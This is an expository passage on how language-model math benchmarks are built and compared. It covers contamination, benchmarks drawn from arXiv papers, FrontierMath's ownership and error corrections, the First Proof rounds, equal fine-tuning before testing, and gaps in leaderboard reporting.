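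The warning doesn't mean that a model has seen the problems. OpenAI's gpt-oss models also came out in August 2025, but their knowledge cutoff is June 2024, before any of the four contests. But a knowledge cutoff usually describes the pretraining data, and a developer can add newer problems during SFT or RL. The safest comparison is between two models that came out before the contest. If the contest is annual, most of those models are out of date by the next one.

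The problem got worse because the best models were solving nearly everything on the remaining contests. MathArena therefore switched to research papers, which appear every day and can supply harder questions.

### Making questions from research papers

ArXivMath takes its questions from arXiv, the site where mathematicians post new papers. At first, a language model wrote the questions from the papers' abstracts. Dekoninck and colleagues replaced this method in August 2026 because models were improving so quickly. The new procedure has four steps:

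1. GPT-6 Astra reads the abstracts of recent papers and rejects about 95% of them as unsuitable.
2. It reads the full text of each remaining paper and writes one question with a single answer, or rejects the paper. It looks especially for open questions and conjectures that the paper settles.
3. In a separate pass, it checks the question against the relevant passages. The paper has to support the answer, the result has to be new, and the question has to include every necessary definition without giving the answer away.
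4. A human reviewer corrects or rejects the question.

Producing one monthly edition takes about $100 in model fees and a day of human review. Running all the models on it costs more, and the team skipped July 2026 for lack of money. Of the 57 questions in the August edition, 25 came from papers that had resolved an open problem. Each edition expires after three months, and the three current ones contain 157 questions. Models can run programs during the test, but they can't use the internet because the source papers are public.

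Two other benchmarks use the same papers. BrokenArXiv prompts models to prove a statement that a recent paper has refuted. One example is that there is a nonabelian group of odd order in which two randomly chosen elements commute with probability 1/17. An answer gets no points if it claims to prove the statement, one if it changes the statement without saying so, two if it admits to having no proof of the original, and three if it recognizes that the statement is false. A model that always admitted to having no proof would score 66.7%, and no open model scores higher. ArXivLean, which has a new edition every quarter, requires proofs that a computer can check.

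The ranking depends on which of these tasks is used. GPT-6.1 Sol leads Opus 5.5 on every current edition of ArXivMath and BrokenArXiv, but Opus leads by 11 points on ArXivLean. Both models had the same protection against contamination on each test, so readers still need to choose a relevant test even when the problems are new.

### How well does the expiry date work?

Dekoninck and colleagues compared scores on editions from before and after each model's release. They found the scores "almost always very consistent" and take this as evidence that the protocol limits contamination.

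That is reassuring about the current editions, but the check can easily miss a real difference in a single model's scores. With 50 questions per edition, one attempt each and an accuracy of 80%, the difference between two editions has a standard error of about 8 points. A consistent pattern across many models is better evidence. Even then, a model released in October may have finished training before the August papers appeared, so the check partly compares two sets of questions that the model had never seen. It is weak evidence of how much scores would rise if a developer did train on an edition.

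ArXivMath may also favor OpenAI models, since an OpenAI model writes its questions and OpenAI models do best on them. Dekoninck and colleagues reply that, across 28 models, ArXivMath scores have a correlation of 0.95 with scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, whose questions human experts wrote. But these models differ so much in ability that the correlation would be high even if ArXivMath's method favored one developer by a few points.

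BrokenArXiv provides a more direct check, because GPT-6.1 Sol took over the automated steps from GPT-6 Astra in September. If this made the questions favor Sol, its lead over Opus 5.5 should have grown, but it shrank from 8.9 points in August to 6.0 in September and 2.4 in October. These changes are small enough to be chance, but they show no sign that the questions favored the model that wrote them.

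### Practising the format

A developer can train for ArXivMath without seeing any of its questions, by making similar ones from older papers. Dekoninck and colleagues did this by running their procedures for ArXivMath and BrokenArXiv on past papers, which produced almost 6,000 questions. They then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B on responses to these questions from Qwen3.6-35B, a much larger model. On questions from April and May, the small model's score rose by 2.8 points on ArXivMath and 10.6 points on a true-or-false version of BrokenArXiv. Its answers also became much shorter.

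The ArXivMath editions up to June averaged 33 questions each, so the gain there is only about two questions and could easily be chance. The other gain is less likely to be chance, but some of it may come from useful mathematics that the student learned from its larger teacher. Training a second copy on the same teacher's answers to ordinary math problems would show how much of the gain comes from the format. The experiment does show that a developer can prepare a model for a test whose questions do not exist yet. Two models have equal exposure to the questions in a new edition, but one of them may still have practiced on thousands of questions of the same kind.

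### Who has the FrontierMath problems?

Secrecy can protect a test for years, as long as no developer has access to the problems. FrontierMath did not meet that condition. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns the 300 problems at the core of the benchmark. OpenAI has the problems and the solutions to all but 50, which Epoch AI set aside. Epoch AI can test any model on the problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.

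Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know this. Epoch AI announced the benchmark in November 2024, but its contract required OpenAI's permission to disclose the funding, which it got shortly before OpenAI announced o3 and its FrontierMath score that December. Epoch AI disclosed the partnership then, but explained OpenAI's ownership and access only later, after criticism. In a reply to the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI said it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems.

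If OpenAI kept to this agreement, its models did not learn from the problems directly. But a promise not to train on the problems doesn't rule out using them to choose between checkpoints or to decide which skills need work. No other developer had this opportunity, though there is no public evidence that OpenAI took it.

The 50 held-out problems, whose solutions OpenAI doesn't have, allow a partial check. If an OpenAI model did much better on the other 240 or so, that would suggest an unfair advantage. With this few problems, the difference in accuracy has a standard error of up to 8 points, so the check could catch a large advantage but not one of 5 points. OpenAI also has the statements of the held-out problems and could in principle have worked out the solutions.

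Tier 4 has its own held-out problems. OpenAI had solutions to only 28 of the 48 private problems in the original version, which leaves the other 20 held out. In September 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 100% on the corrected version in Epoch AI's own test. Epoch AI had removed seven problems by then, so Sol solved at least 13 problems whose solutions OpenAI had not received. Access to the solutions therefore can't explain the whole score. It could still have affected earlier comparisons, when the leading models solved only a third of the problems.

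Keeping the problems secret also changes how Epoch AI can run the test. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports that Epoch AI ran DeepSeek-V3.2 through another provider, Fireworks, for data security. Fireworks returned so many errors that Epoch AI scored the model on a random sample of 100 problems from the lower tiers. The model did equally well through both providers on public benchmarks, so switching providers probably didn't bias its score, but using a sample made the score less precise.

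### Errors in 42% of the problems

In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A human review then found errors in even more of them. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the June 12 version corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, or 42% in total.

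Earlier fixes show how such errors affect a score. The statement of one public problem contained a mistake, and several models had correctly answered the problem as written. In January 2026, Epoch AI found that its grader had been rejecting correct answers to a Tier 4 problem. Only GPT-5 Pro and four versions of GPT-5.2 had solved it, so the error had lowered only OpenAI's scores. Each problem is worth 2.1 points on the 48-problem test.

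Most errors evidently affected the models more evenly. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose for all models in the new version and that the rankings stayed similar. Anthropic's Fable 5 led with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. The announcement doesn't compare the old and new scores, so it doesn't show how much the correction raised each model's score or whether models with close scores switched ranks.

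Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a company blog post, gives one such pair for Tier 4, with GPT-5.5 rising from about 35% to about 72.5%. That rise is slightly more than the corrections and removals could produce on their own. A score of 35% is 17 of the 48 private problems. Epoch AI corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed seven, which leaves 41 private ones. Even if GPT-5.5 had failed all 12 flawed problems before and solved them all afterward, and had lost none of its 17 to the removals, its new score would be 29 of 41, or 71%. Either the figures are imprecise or something else changed too, such as the answers the model happened to give when Epoch AI ran it again.

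The same calculation applies to the rise in the best Tier 4 score from 31% in January to 100% in September. The January leader solved 15 of 48 problems and could have solved at most 27 of the 41 in the corrected set, or 66%. So at least 34 points of the rise came from better results on the corrected set, and up to 35 may have come from correcting the test.

Errors also distorted predictions about the benchmark. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* found that models had solved 57% of the problems at least once across all available runs. It estimated that running the same models many more times would still leave the total below 70%. Only 58% of the original problems turned out to be free of known errors. The published figures don't show whether the solved problems were mostly the error-free ones, but errors probably accounted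 for much of the apparent limit.

Outsiders had almost no chance of finding these errors. Only 12 of the 350 problems are public, and Epoch AI publishes the models' working only for those. When a strong model failed a private problem, readers could not check whether the model or the answer key was wrong. The LessWrong post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* reports that the first public example contained a formula that made no sense. The mathematician who wrote the problem confirmed the mistake, which apparently nobody had reported before. OpenAI was the only developer that could have checked most of the other problems.

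MathArena's public questions contain errors too, but anyone who suspects an error can check the question, the source paper and the models' answers. Private benchmarks don't allow this, which is one reason Balunovic and colleagues object to them. They also criticize the selective access and the expense, citing the $500,000 prize pool that the organizers of Humanity's Last Exam needed to attract questions.

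### First Proof

Organizers can also keep a test secret until the models have taken it and then publish it, as First Proof did for its second round in June 2026. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the ten problems, which mathematicians had solved in their own research but not yet published. Each had a proof of at most eight pages. The contributors agreed not to work for AI companies during the project and could show their problems to a model only through a service that stored no data.

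The organizers ran four systems themselves. One was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and the other three were programs, built by academic teams, that call public models many times and have them check the work. Each system had 24 hours for all ten problems, with no human help. Thirty mathematicians graded the solutions without knowing which system had written each one. At least two of them reviewed each solution, and it passed if it needed no more than minor revisions. OpenAI and Anthropic donated to the project but did not get the problems in advance.

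At least one system solved seven of the ten problems. The best system was ProofCouncil, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, which uses ChatGPT 5.5 Pro as its main model. ProofCouncil cost $3,186 to run, compared with $117 for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro alone.

Experts can grade work that can't be checked against an answer key. Problem 3 asks for which probabilities *p* a certain inequality always holds. The contributors could prove it only for values of *p* up to 10⁻⁴⁶. ProofCouncil missed the conjecture on which the contributors' proof depends, but proved the inequality for other values, including 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. All three referees passed ProofCouncil's answer and considered part of the result new.

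However, the final count depends on how graders treat borderline solutions. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, therefore gives ProofCouncil six or seven correct solutions and ChatGPT four or five. *ProofCouncil* (2026), the developers' own paper, counts six for their system and four for ChatGPT, but leaves out Problem 10. On one of the nine problems it covers, ProofCouncil produced nothing because of repeated timeouts at OpenAI. First Proof's later figures imply seven for ProofCouncil and five for ChatGPT. With only ten problems, each disputed grade changes a system's score by 10 percentage points.

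A lead of two problems out of ten is also very weak evidence. Even if ProofCouncil solved every problem ChatGPT did and two more, two equally good systems would produce a gap at least that large half the time. The result fits the organizers' view that such programs can improve on their base model, but it can't establish that for this pair.

An unpublished problem can still closely resemble published work. Richard Schwartz contributed a variant of a question about paper Möbius bands that he had answered in a 2025 article after working on it for about four years. He expected a good graduate student who knew the article to solve the variant fairly quickly. Three systems solved it, all by adapting his published proof, and some kept his labels without citing the article. Finding the right paper and adapting its argument is a useful research skill, but a model that had never seen the article would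 have faced a much harder problem.

The selection process may also have favored ChatGPT slightly. Contributors first tried their problems on several models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none of those models solved any of the final ten. They couldn't try ChatGPT 5.5 Pro because it wasn't available without data storage. The Princeton team's system ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, so it was tested only on problems that its base model had failed. The organizers discarded only two candidates at this stage, so the effect is probably small.

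### Openness and secrecy compared

| | ArXivMath | FrontierMath | First Proof, second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior exposure | Unlikely if training ended before the papers appeared | OpenAI has most problems and solutions | Problems unpublished, but some close to published work |
| Who can check it | Anyone | Epoch AI and, for most problems, OpenAI | Anyone, after the test |
| Cost | About $100 and a day of review per edition, plus running the models | Experts write and review every problem | 30 referees for two days, plus $117 to $4,799 per system |
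| Size | 157 current questions | 338 problems | 10 problems |
| Comparison over time | New questions every month | Same problems, apart from corrections | New problems every round |

Tests with fewer problems can reliably detect only larger differences between systems. The smallest difference that a test will usually detect with one attempt per problem is about 10 points on FrontierMath, 14 on the current ArXivMath questions and 57 on First Proof, under the same assumptions that gave 33 points for one year of AIME. First Proof is therefore more useful for showing what kind of mathematics a system can do than for ranking systems.

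Old and new FrontierMath scores are comparable only for models that Epoch AI has tested under both the old and new conditions. Epoch AI increased the token budget tenfold in November 2025 and reran only a selection of recent models, then corrected the problems seven months later. These changes weaken what should be FrontierMath's main advantage, a fixed set of problems that makes scores comparable from year to year.

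MathArena's difficulty changes each month. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 64.2% on the September edition of ArXivMath and 45.7% on the October edition, although the model had not changed. The gap between two models on the same edition can vary less. GPT-6.1 Sol led Opus 5.5 by 10.5, 9.4 and 10.6 points on the three current editions.

First Proof changed both its problems and its rules for the third round, in October 2026. Wrong solutions now receive negative scores, so a system that is unsure may do better by submitting nothing. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil solved nine of ten problems and GPT-6 Astra seven, each two more than in the previous round. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against pooling the two rounds. Comparing them to measure progress calls for the same caution, since the October problems may have been easier.

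Testing older models on new problems would solve much of this, because a model can't have trained on problems that appeared after it was finished. The organizers could give ChatGPT 5.5 Pro the October problems, without internet access, for about the $117 it cost in June. Its score and GPT-6 Astra's would then come from the same ten problems. MathArena can test older models on each new edition as long as their developers keep them available.

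Publishing problems once they no longer distinguish between the best models would also make secret tests easier to trust. FrontierMath would lose little by doing this, now that a model has solved all of Tier 4, and outsiders could check the corrections. But Epoch AI needs OpenAI's permission to publish the problems OpenAI owns.

Unsolved problems don't need to be kept secret, because nobody has the answers. Burnham explains that solutions to the public problems in FrontierMath Erdős will eventually enter training data, but that Epoch AI can then exclude any problem solved before a model's training ended.

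However, models solve very few of these problems. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 problems in the official run, which cost about $20,000. Further attempts, with larger budgets and different settings, raised the total to five and the cost to more than $220,000. The model proved one conjecture in all four attempts, but two others in only one attempt out of three. With so few solutions, two models of quite different ability could easily get the same score.

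## Can models be given equal preparation before the test?

A model can have an advantage on a test even if none of the problems have leaked, as the small model trained on ArXivMath-style questions did. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this "training on the test task", a term that covers any use of knowledge about a benchmark to shape a model's training. For example, the Qwen team added instruction data to the pretraining of Qwen 1.5, and Google and Meta chose the pretraining mix for Gemma and Llama 3 partly based on benchmark results.

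Training a model on mathematics before the test is legitimate, unlike training it on the test problems. Most people who want a model for mathematics would like it to have practised. But developers supply very different amounts of practice, and a model's score doesn't show how much practice contributed to it.

### Practice without leaked problems

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues separated practice from leaked problems by changing the format of two multiple-choice benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag. In the standard format, the evaluator checks which of the four options the model gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question, without showing it the options together. Models trained after November 2023 did no better in the standard format than older models trained with the same amount of computing.

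The team then listed the four options under each question and asked for a letter. The newer models now led by 12.0 points on ARC and 11.4 on HellaSwag. Memorizing the questions would probably have helped in both formats, so the lead more likely came from practice at picking letters. After every model practised on multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, the gaps shrank to 1.4 and 0.9 points.

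### Fine-tuning every model on the same data

The remedy is to give every model the same practice before the test. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare this to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. Afterward, other athletes took up altitude training, and the organizers did not ban it.

They tried the remedy on 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, using GSM8K and a general knowledge test called MMLU. Newer models often train on more data, so the team used a regression to compare models at equal computing:

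$$A = \alpha\max(0,\ \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r + \epsilon.$$

Here $A$ is accuracy and $C$ is pretraining compute, estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Accuracy stays at the guessing rate $r$ until $\log C$ reaches $c_e$, then rises linearly with $\log C$. $N$ is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, and $\epsilon$ is noise. $\theta$ is how much more accurate newer models are, on average, than older models with the same compute.

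On GSM8K, that lead was 19.1 points. The team then fine-tuned every model on about 600,000 math problems from two public datasets, and the lead fell to 0.5 points, which is not statistically significant. Older models gained much more from the fine-tuning than newer ones. On MMLU, the lead fell from 7.3 points to 0.5 after fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions. Among 36 instruction-tuned and chat models, the GSM8K lead also fell, from 15.4 points to 2.7.

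The team also created a head start on purpose by fine-tuning copies of the older models on the math data, which put the copies 22.3 points ahead of the originals on GSM8K. Fine-tuning both groups reduced the difference to 0.6 points. This is good evidence that the method can remove an advantage gained from practice.

This result is weaker evidence that practice was the newer models' only advantage. In a related regression, their remaining lead on GSM8K is 0.0 points with a standard error of 3.2, so a real difference of up to about six points in either direction is possible. On the hardest problems in MATH, the lead fell only from 1.6 to 1.3 points and stayed significant. The team suggests that the practice data didn't resemble those problems closely enough, since it contained far less mathematical notation. The newer models may also have learned more advanced mathematics.

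Equal practice also doesn't remove contamination. A model that has memorized test answers may still remember them after fine-tuning.

### Do benchmarks agree afterward?

If unequal practice distorts rankings, giving models equal practice should make their rankings more similar across benchmarks. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tested this in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, using 24 benchmarks and 61 models of up to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model separately for each benchmark. Each time, they tried three learning rates (the size of each training update) and kept the version that did best on separate validation questions.

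Kendall's $\tau$ measures agreement between two benchmarks as the share of model pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. By this measure, average agreement rose from 0.52 to 0.76 after the practice, and it rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Agreement between the two math benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, rose from 0.55 to 0.84. The 61 models form 1,830 pairs, so these two benchmarks put roughly 410 pairs in opposite orders before the practice and 150 after it.

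Much of this agreement comes from differences in model size, so it doesn't help anyone choose between two models of the same size. Among models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, equal practice raised average agreement across all the benchmarks only from 0.19 to 0.28. Two benchmarks would still put a typical pair of these models in opposite orders about 36% of the time. Zhang and colleagues expected lower agreement among models of similar size, because pretraining compute accounts for much of the difference between models.

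### An invented example

Suppose two developers release models of the same size, and neither model has seen any of the test problems. The numbers here are invented.

| | Contest-style practice before release | Score as released | Score after 600,000 more practice problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 500,000 problems | 62% | 65% |
| Model B | None | 48% | 71% |

The first ranking is right for someone who will use the models as they are, because Model A solves more problems and the reason doesn't matter to this user. The second ranking measures what Zhang and colleagues call a model's potential, so it is right for someone who plans to train one of the models further on mathematics. It also suggests that Model B's developer did a better job of pretraining, which the released scores didn't show.

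A has now seen 1.1 million problems and B 600,000, so their total practice is still unequal. The comparison is fair only if both have reached the point where more practice hardly helps. A's small gain suggests that A has reached it. An evaluator could check B by giving it another 500,000 problems.

### Equal preparation for reasoning models

Neither of these experiments included models that write long solutions. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) tried the idea on reasoning models, using reinforcement learning instead of fine-tuning on solutions. The method first trains the model on a single problem with a known answer to teach it the format. It then trains the model on the test questions without their answers, rewarding the most common answer among 32 attempts.

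The comparison covered Qwen2.5-Math-7B and models trained from it, including Oat-Zero and LIMR. In the original papers, the trained models averaged 27 points higher than the base model. After all the models received the same preparation, the gap almost disappeared. DeepSeek's distilled model still kept its lead, probably because it had learned from a much stronger teacher model.

Wang and Heckel conclude that many published gains come from familiarity with the task, not better reasoning. But the comparison exaggerates the effect of preparation, because the 27 points come from published scores, and papers on these models often measured the base model badly. In one of their Llama comparisons, the published MATH-500 scores were 0.6% for the base model and 50.0% for the model trained from it. After preparation, the scores were 40.5% and 46.3%, so the trained model still led by almost 6 points.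 The base model can't have learned that much mathematics from one solved problem and its own answers, so most of the original gap must have come from the prompt or the answer format.

The preparation is also a form of reinforcement learning, so it gives the base model much of the treatment being tested. The safest conclusion is that a short run of reinforcement learning could provide most of the benefit of the longer training.

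Training on the test questions, even without the answers, could give models an unfair advantage on those questions. Wang and Heckel trained models on half of MATH-500 and found that they scored almost the same on the other half. But the training might still help models recall answers memorized in pretraining, which could raise scores on both halves. Qwen2.5-Math-7B can recite much of MATH-500, and in *Spurious Rewards*, rewarding majority answers worked much better on Qwen than on most other models. The method is therefore safer for comparing models with the same base than for comparing model families.

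Wang and Heckel also limited answers to 3,072 tokens, about half the average length of the math solutions that DeepSeek's distilled models learned from. The distilled model still kept its lead, so the lead might have been larger with a higher limit.

### Damage, data and closed models

Fine-tuning can make a good model worse. *SRFT* (2025), which compares ways of combining SFT and reinforcement learning, applied SFT to a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B already trained with reinforcement learning. The resulting model scored 73.6% on MATH-500, above the original base model's 64.8%, but fell below the base model on AMC (40.4% against 44.8%) and AIME 2024 (10.5% against 14.1%). The AIME drop is only about one problem. Still, it would be misleading to treat the lower scores as a measure of the model's potential.

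Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues had a similar problem with several newer models, whose accuracy fell until the team lowered the learning rate. They later tried five learning rates for the newer models on MMLU and used the best one, but the result hardly changed. Zhang and colleagues chose a learning rate for each model and kept the original score if fine-tuning didn't help. Such precautions prevent the worst damage, but they can't show that a reasoning model has reached its potential.

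The choice of practice data matters too. Wang and Heckel fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets, and its MATH-500 score varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset. Their own method uses a single solved problem, and changing that problem moved the score by less than 1 point. The 16-point spread comes from one model, so it doesn't show that the choice of data would change a ranking. A ranking could change only if a dataset suited some models better than others. That could easily happen with reasoning models, since training on short solutions might make them stop working too soon.

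Equal preparation is also slow. On GSM8K with a small model, Wang and Heckel found that fine-tuning and testing took 32 times as long as testing alone, and their own method took 6.6 times as long. Zhang and colleagues reply that evaluators would need fewer benchmarks, because the rankings on different benchmarks agree. That works for models of very different sizes, but the low agreement among 7-billion-parameter models suggests that one benchmark would not be enough to choose between them. AIME has no official training set, so evaluators would have to assemble one.

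Many closed models are even harder to include, because some providers don't easily allow fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues argue that this is the providers' fault and that the method gives them a reason to change. *Leaderboard Incentives* supports this argument with a game-theory model in which developers can spend resources on raising their benchmark scores. Under current rules, the game has no Nash equilibrium, a state in which no developer can gain by changing its own strategy alone. If the evaluator tunes every model before testing, the game has one equilibrium, in which the models are ranked by their underlying quality. This gives organizers a reason to adopt the rule, but it doesn't help anyone compare closed models today.

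Putting solved examples in the prompt is a weaker substitute for fine-tuning, but it doesn't require access to the model's weights. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, five examples raised average agreement from 0.52 to 0.61, over a third of the improvement from fine-tuning.

Buyers who will use a model as sold have little need for scores measured after equal preparation. Zhang and colleagues accept this and recommend publishing scores from both before and after the preparation.

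### Matched comparisons

Researchers can show more directly that a training method works by comparing models that were trained from the same base model with the same data and computing budget. Both models then start with the same practice from pretraining, so nobody has to equalize it afterward.

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) comes close to this design. It trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same math dataset, one to imitate a teacher's solutions and the other with reinforcement learning on the correct answers. The reinforcement learning copy scored higher, with 55.7% on AIME 2024 and 87.8% on MATH-500. In DeepSeek's comparison on Qwen2.5-32B, imitation scored much higher. These results don't contradict each other, because the two experiments used different base models, teachers and data.

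*Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) found that the better method can depend on the base model and the amount of data. In its tests of models that handle both images and text, SFT did better on weaker models and needed only 2,000 examples to match reinforcement learning with 20,000. Reinforcement learning gained more on larger models with more data. A matched comparison therefore shows which method is better for the base model and dataset tested, but the result may not hold for others.

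It is also hard to match data and computing at the same time. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 problems and each solution takes 5,000 tokens. Three passes of SFT process 150 million tokens. One pass of reinforcement learning with 16 attempts per problem processes 800 million, and the model has to generate them first. The two copies see the same problems, but SFT also gets the teacher's solutions, which took computing to produce. Giving SFT more passes may not use the extra computing well, since *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) found that the gains from SFT levelled off after five or six passes. A plot of score against total computing, with the teacher's share shown separately, would be more informative than a comparison at a single matched budget.

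Training settings raise a similar problem. *OpenDataArena* (2025), a project that compares fine-tuning datasets, keeps the software and settings the same so that only the data varies, but the fixed settings may suit some datasets better than others. *SRFT* instead tuned the settings for each of its baseline methods. This is fairer when the methods differ, provided each gets the same amount of tuning.

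A faulty baseline can make even a carefully designed comparison misleading. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes how some new methods appeared to beat ordinary SFT followed by reinforcement learning because of bugs in the training software. Once researchers fixed the bugs, the ordinary pipeline did best.

The result also depends on when researchers compare the copies. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* applied reinforcement learning to several SFT models with very different scores, and the gaps narrowed sharply. A dataset that looks much better after SFT may add little to the finished model, so a developer who plans to use both stages should compare datasets after both.

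Testing two methods on two base models with three training seeds each would take 12 training runs. That would show whether the same method wins on both base models and roughly how much the results vary between runs. Using small models would keep the compute manageable, but a different method may win on larger ones.

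## What do leaderboards do with scores that were measured differently?

A leaderboard puts many models' scores in one column, so readers compare them even when different people measured them under different rules. MathArena and Vals AI avoid much of this problem by running every model themselves. Other sites copy scores from developers' announcements and model cards. Epoch AI uses a statistical model to combine its own results with other people's, and this method can also compare models that were tested on different benchmarks.

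### Tables of collected scores

LLM Reference's *AIME 2025* table collects scores for 44 models. Each entry has fields for the benchmark version, the harness and the evaluator. In October 2026, the harness and evaluator fields read "Not recorded" for all of the top 25 models, and four of those entries had no version either. Three others were labeled "AIME 2026", which is a different set of problems.

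Such gaps can put models in the wrong order. The 16th entry lists a score of 93.3% and a date of February 17, 2025, but no version. The score and date match xAI's announcement of Grok 3, where the score came from a majority vote of 64 answers. Grok 4 is four places lower with 91.7%, and its entry specifies single attempts without tools. The table therefore seems to rank Grok 3 above its successor, although Grok 3 scored only 77.3% on single attempts.

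Some of the missing information is in notes. The harness field for Aleph Alpha's Kolibri-1 is blank too, but a note below it gives the evaluation software and the effort level. According to the note, the listed 96.9% is for a version of the model in an 8-bit number format, while the 16-bit version's model card gives 95.8%. LLM Reference recommends using the scores to shortlist models and urges caution when the differences are small.

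LLM Stats, another collector, labels its entries by who measured them. When its *AIME 2026* leaderboard covered 12 models, it had 12 self-reported results and no verified ones. Its *AIME 2025* leaderboard had 113 self-reported results and also no verified ones.

Developers' self-reported GPQA-Diamond scores mostly held up when Epoch AI reran the test. But developers choose their own settings, and people compiling scores often can't find out what they were. In 2024, Anthropic reported 65% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA-Diamond, while Epoch AI's 16 runs averaged 55%. Epoch AI attributed the gap to the settings but couldn't say which one, because published scores often come without the prompt and temperature.

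Automatic collection can also attach a score to the wrong model. The site AI Stats listed GPT-5 Pro at 92.8% in a GPQA table, using a score from GPT-5.4, which was released seven months later. The entry labeled the match an "inferred family alias" but still marked the score as self-reported.

### Running every model

An organization that runs every model itself can use the same problems, counting rule and grader for all of them. Artificial Analysis' *AIME 2025 Benchmark* is a table of scores measured this way, with GPT-5.2 first at 99.0%. Running every model is expensive, which limits how many models and benchmarks an evaluator can cover.

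Scores that a leaderboard measures itself can still be wrong. Dekoninck and colleagues also found that the provider of the GLM models was cutting off requests after several minutes without output, so the model failed on problems that needed long solutions. Some of their errors stayed on the public leaderboard for a while. However, an evaluator who finds a fault can rerun the model, and publishing the outputs and settings helps other people find faults. A user of MathArena's site was the first to suspect that the limit of 20 tool calls was hurting open models.

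### Which scores developers choose to publish

A table of scores collected from developers would have large gaps even if every score were perfectly documented, because developers report different benchmarks. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) catalogs every benchmark that 11 developers highlighted when announcing 139 model releases in 2025. Its dataset, Benchmarking-Cultures-25, contains 231 benchmarks, about 50 of which test mathematics. Of the 231, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 38.5% appeared in only one release.

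AIME 2025, the most common benchmark, appeared in only 46.8% of the announcements analyzed. Two of those announcements picked at random would both include it about 22% of the time. The 2025 Harvard–MIT tournament appeared in 16.0%, so both would include it between 2 and 3% of the time.

These figures somewhat exaggerate the gaps, because Baack and colleagues left out model cards and research papers, where developers often publish more results. The dataset also can't show whether the unpublished scores were worse. But developers have an incentive to highlight their best results, and doing so creates a bias even if every published number is accurate.

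Suppose a model's scores on five equally hard benchmarks vary around 80% with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the developer publishes only the best two, the published scores will average about 84%. An equally good model whose developer publishes all five will average 80%. This bias is larger when the model has real strengths and weaknesses, or when its developer has trained it for the published benchmarks.

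Differences in difficulty between benchmarks distort averages too when some scores are missing. If two identical models score 95% on AIME, 91% on HMMT and 40% on FrontierMath, but only one developer publishes the FrontierMath score, that developer's model will average 75% and the other 93%.

### Combining incomplete results

Item response theory can correct for the difference in difficulty. Test designers developed it to compare students who had taken different exams. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) adapts the idea to AI models, and Epoch AI uses this approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, each model $m$ has a capability $C_m$, and each benchmark $b$ has a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$. The slope determines how quickly scores rise with capability. The expected score is

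$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}.$$

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Epoch AI estimates all three quantities together from the available scores, then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has an ECI of 130 and GPT-5 has 150.

The method can compare two models that have no benchmark in common, as long as other models' scores connect the benchmarks. For example, Model A might score 73% on an easy benchmark and Model B 73% on a hard one, where both benchmarks have a slope of 1. If a third model scores 88% on the easy benchmark and 50% on the hard one, the benchmarks are 2 units apart in difficulty, so B is 2 units more capable than A. The formula predicts that A would score 27% on the hard benchmark and that B would score 95% on the easy one.

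These estimates depend on the third model's scores being accurate. If contamination had raised its easy score from 88% to 95%, the two benchmarks would appear 3 units apart, and A's predicted score on the hard one would fall to 12%. In a real index, many models connect the benchmarks, so one bad score distorts the estimates much less. But Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges that new results for some models can still change other models' scores.

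Scores near the maximum provide little information about capability. Epoch AI estimates a slope of 0.21 for the puzzle test ARC-AGI. At that slope, a rise from 50% to 53% corresponds to 0.6 ECI points, while a rise from 95% to 98% corresponds to 4.5, so a small measurement error has a much larger effect near the maximum. Epoch AI only includes models with at least four scores between 10% and 90%.

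Dekoninck and colleagues apply the same formula to individual questions instead of whole benchmarks. MathArena's "expected performance" averages a model's scores over all current questions, using actual scores for the questions it attempted and predicted scores for the rest. To test the predictions, they hid one benchmark result at a time and predicted it from the model's other results. The predictions were off by 5.5 points on average, which is accurate enough to separate strong models from weak ones but not to rank close competitors.

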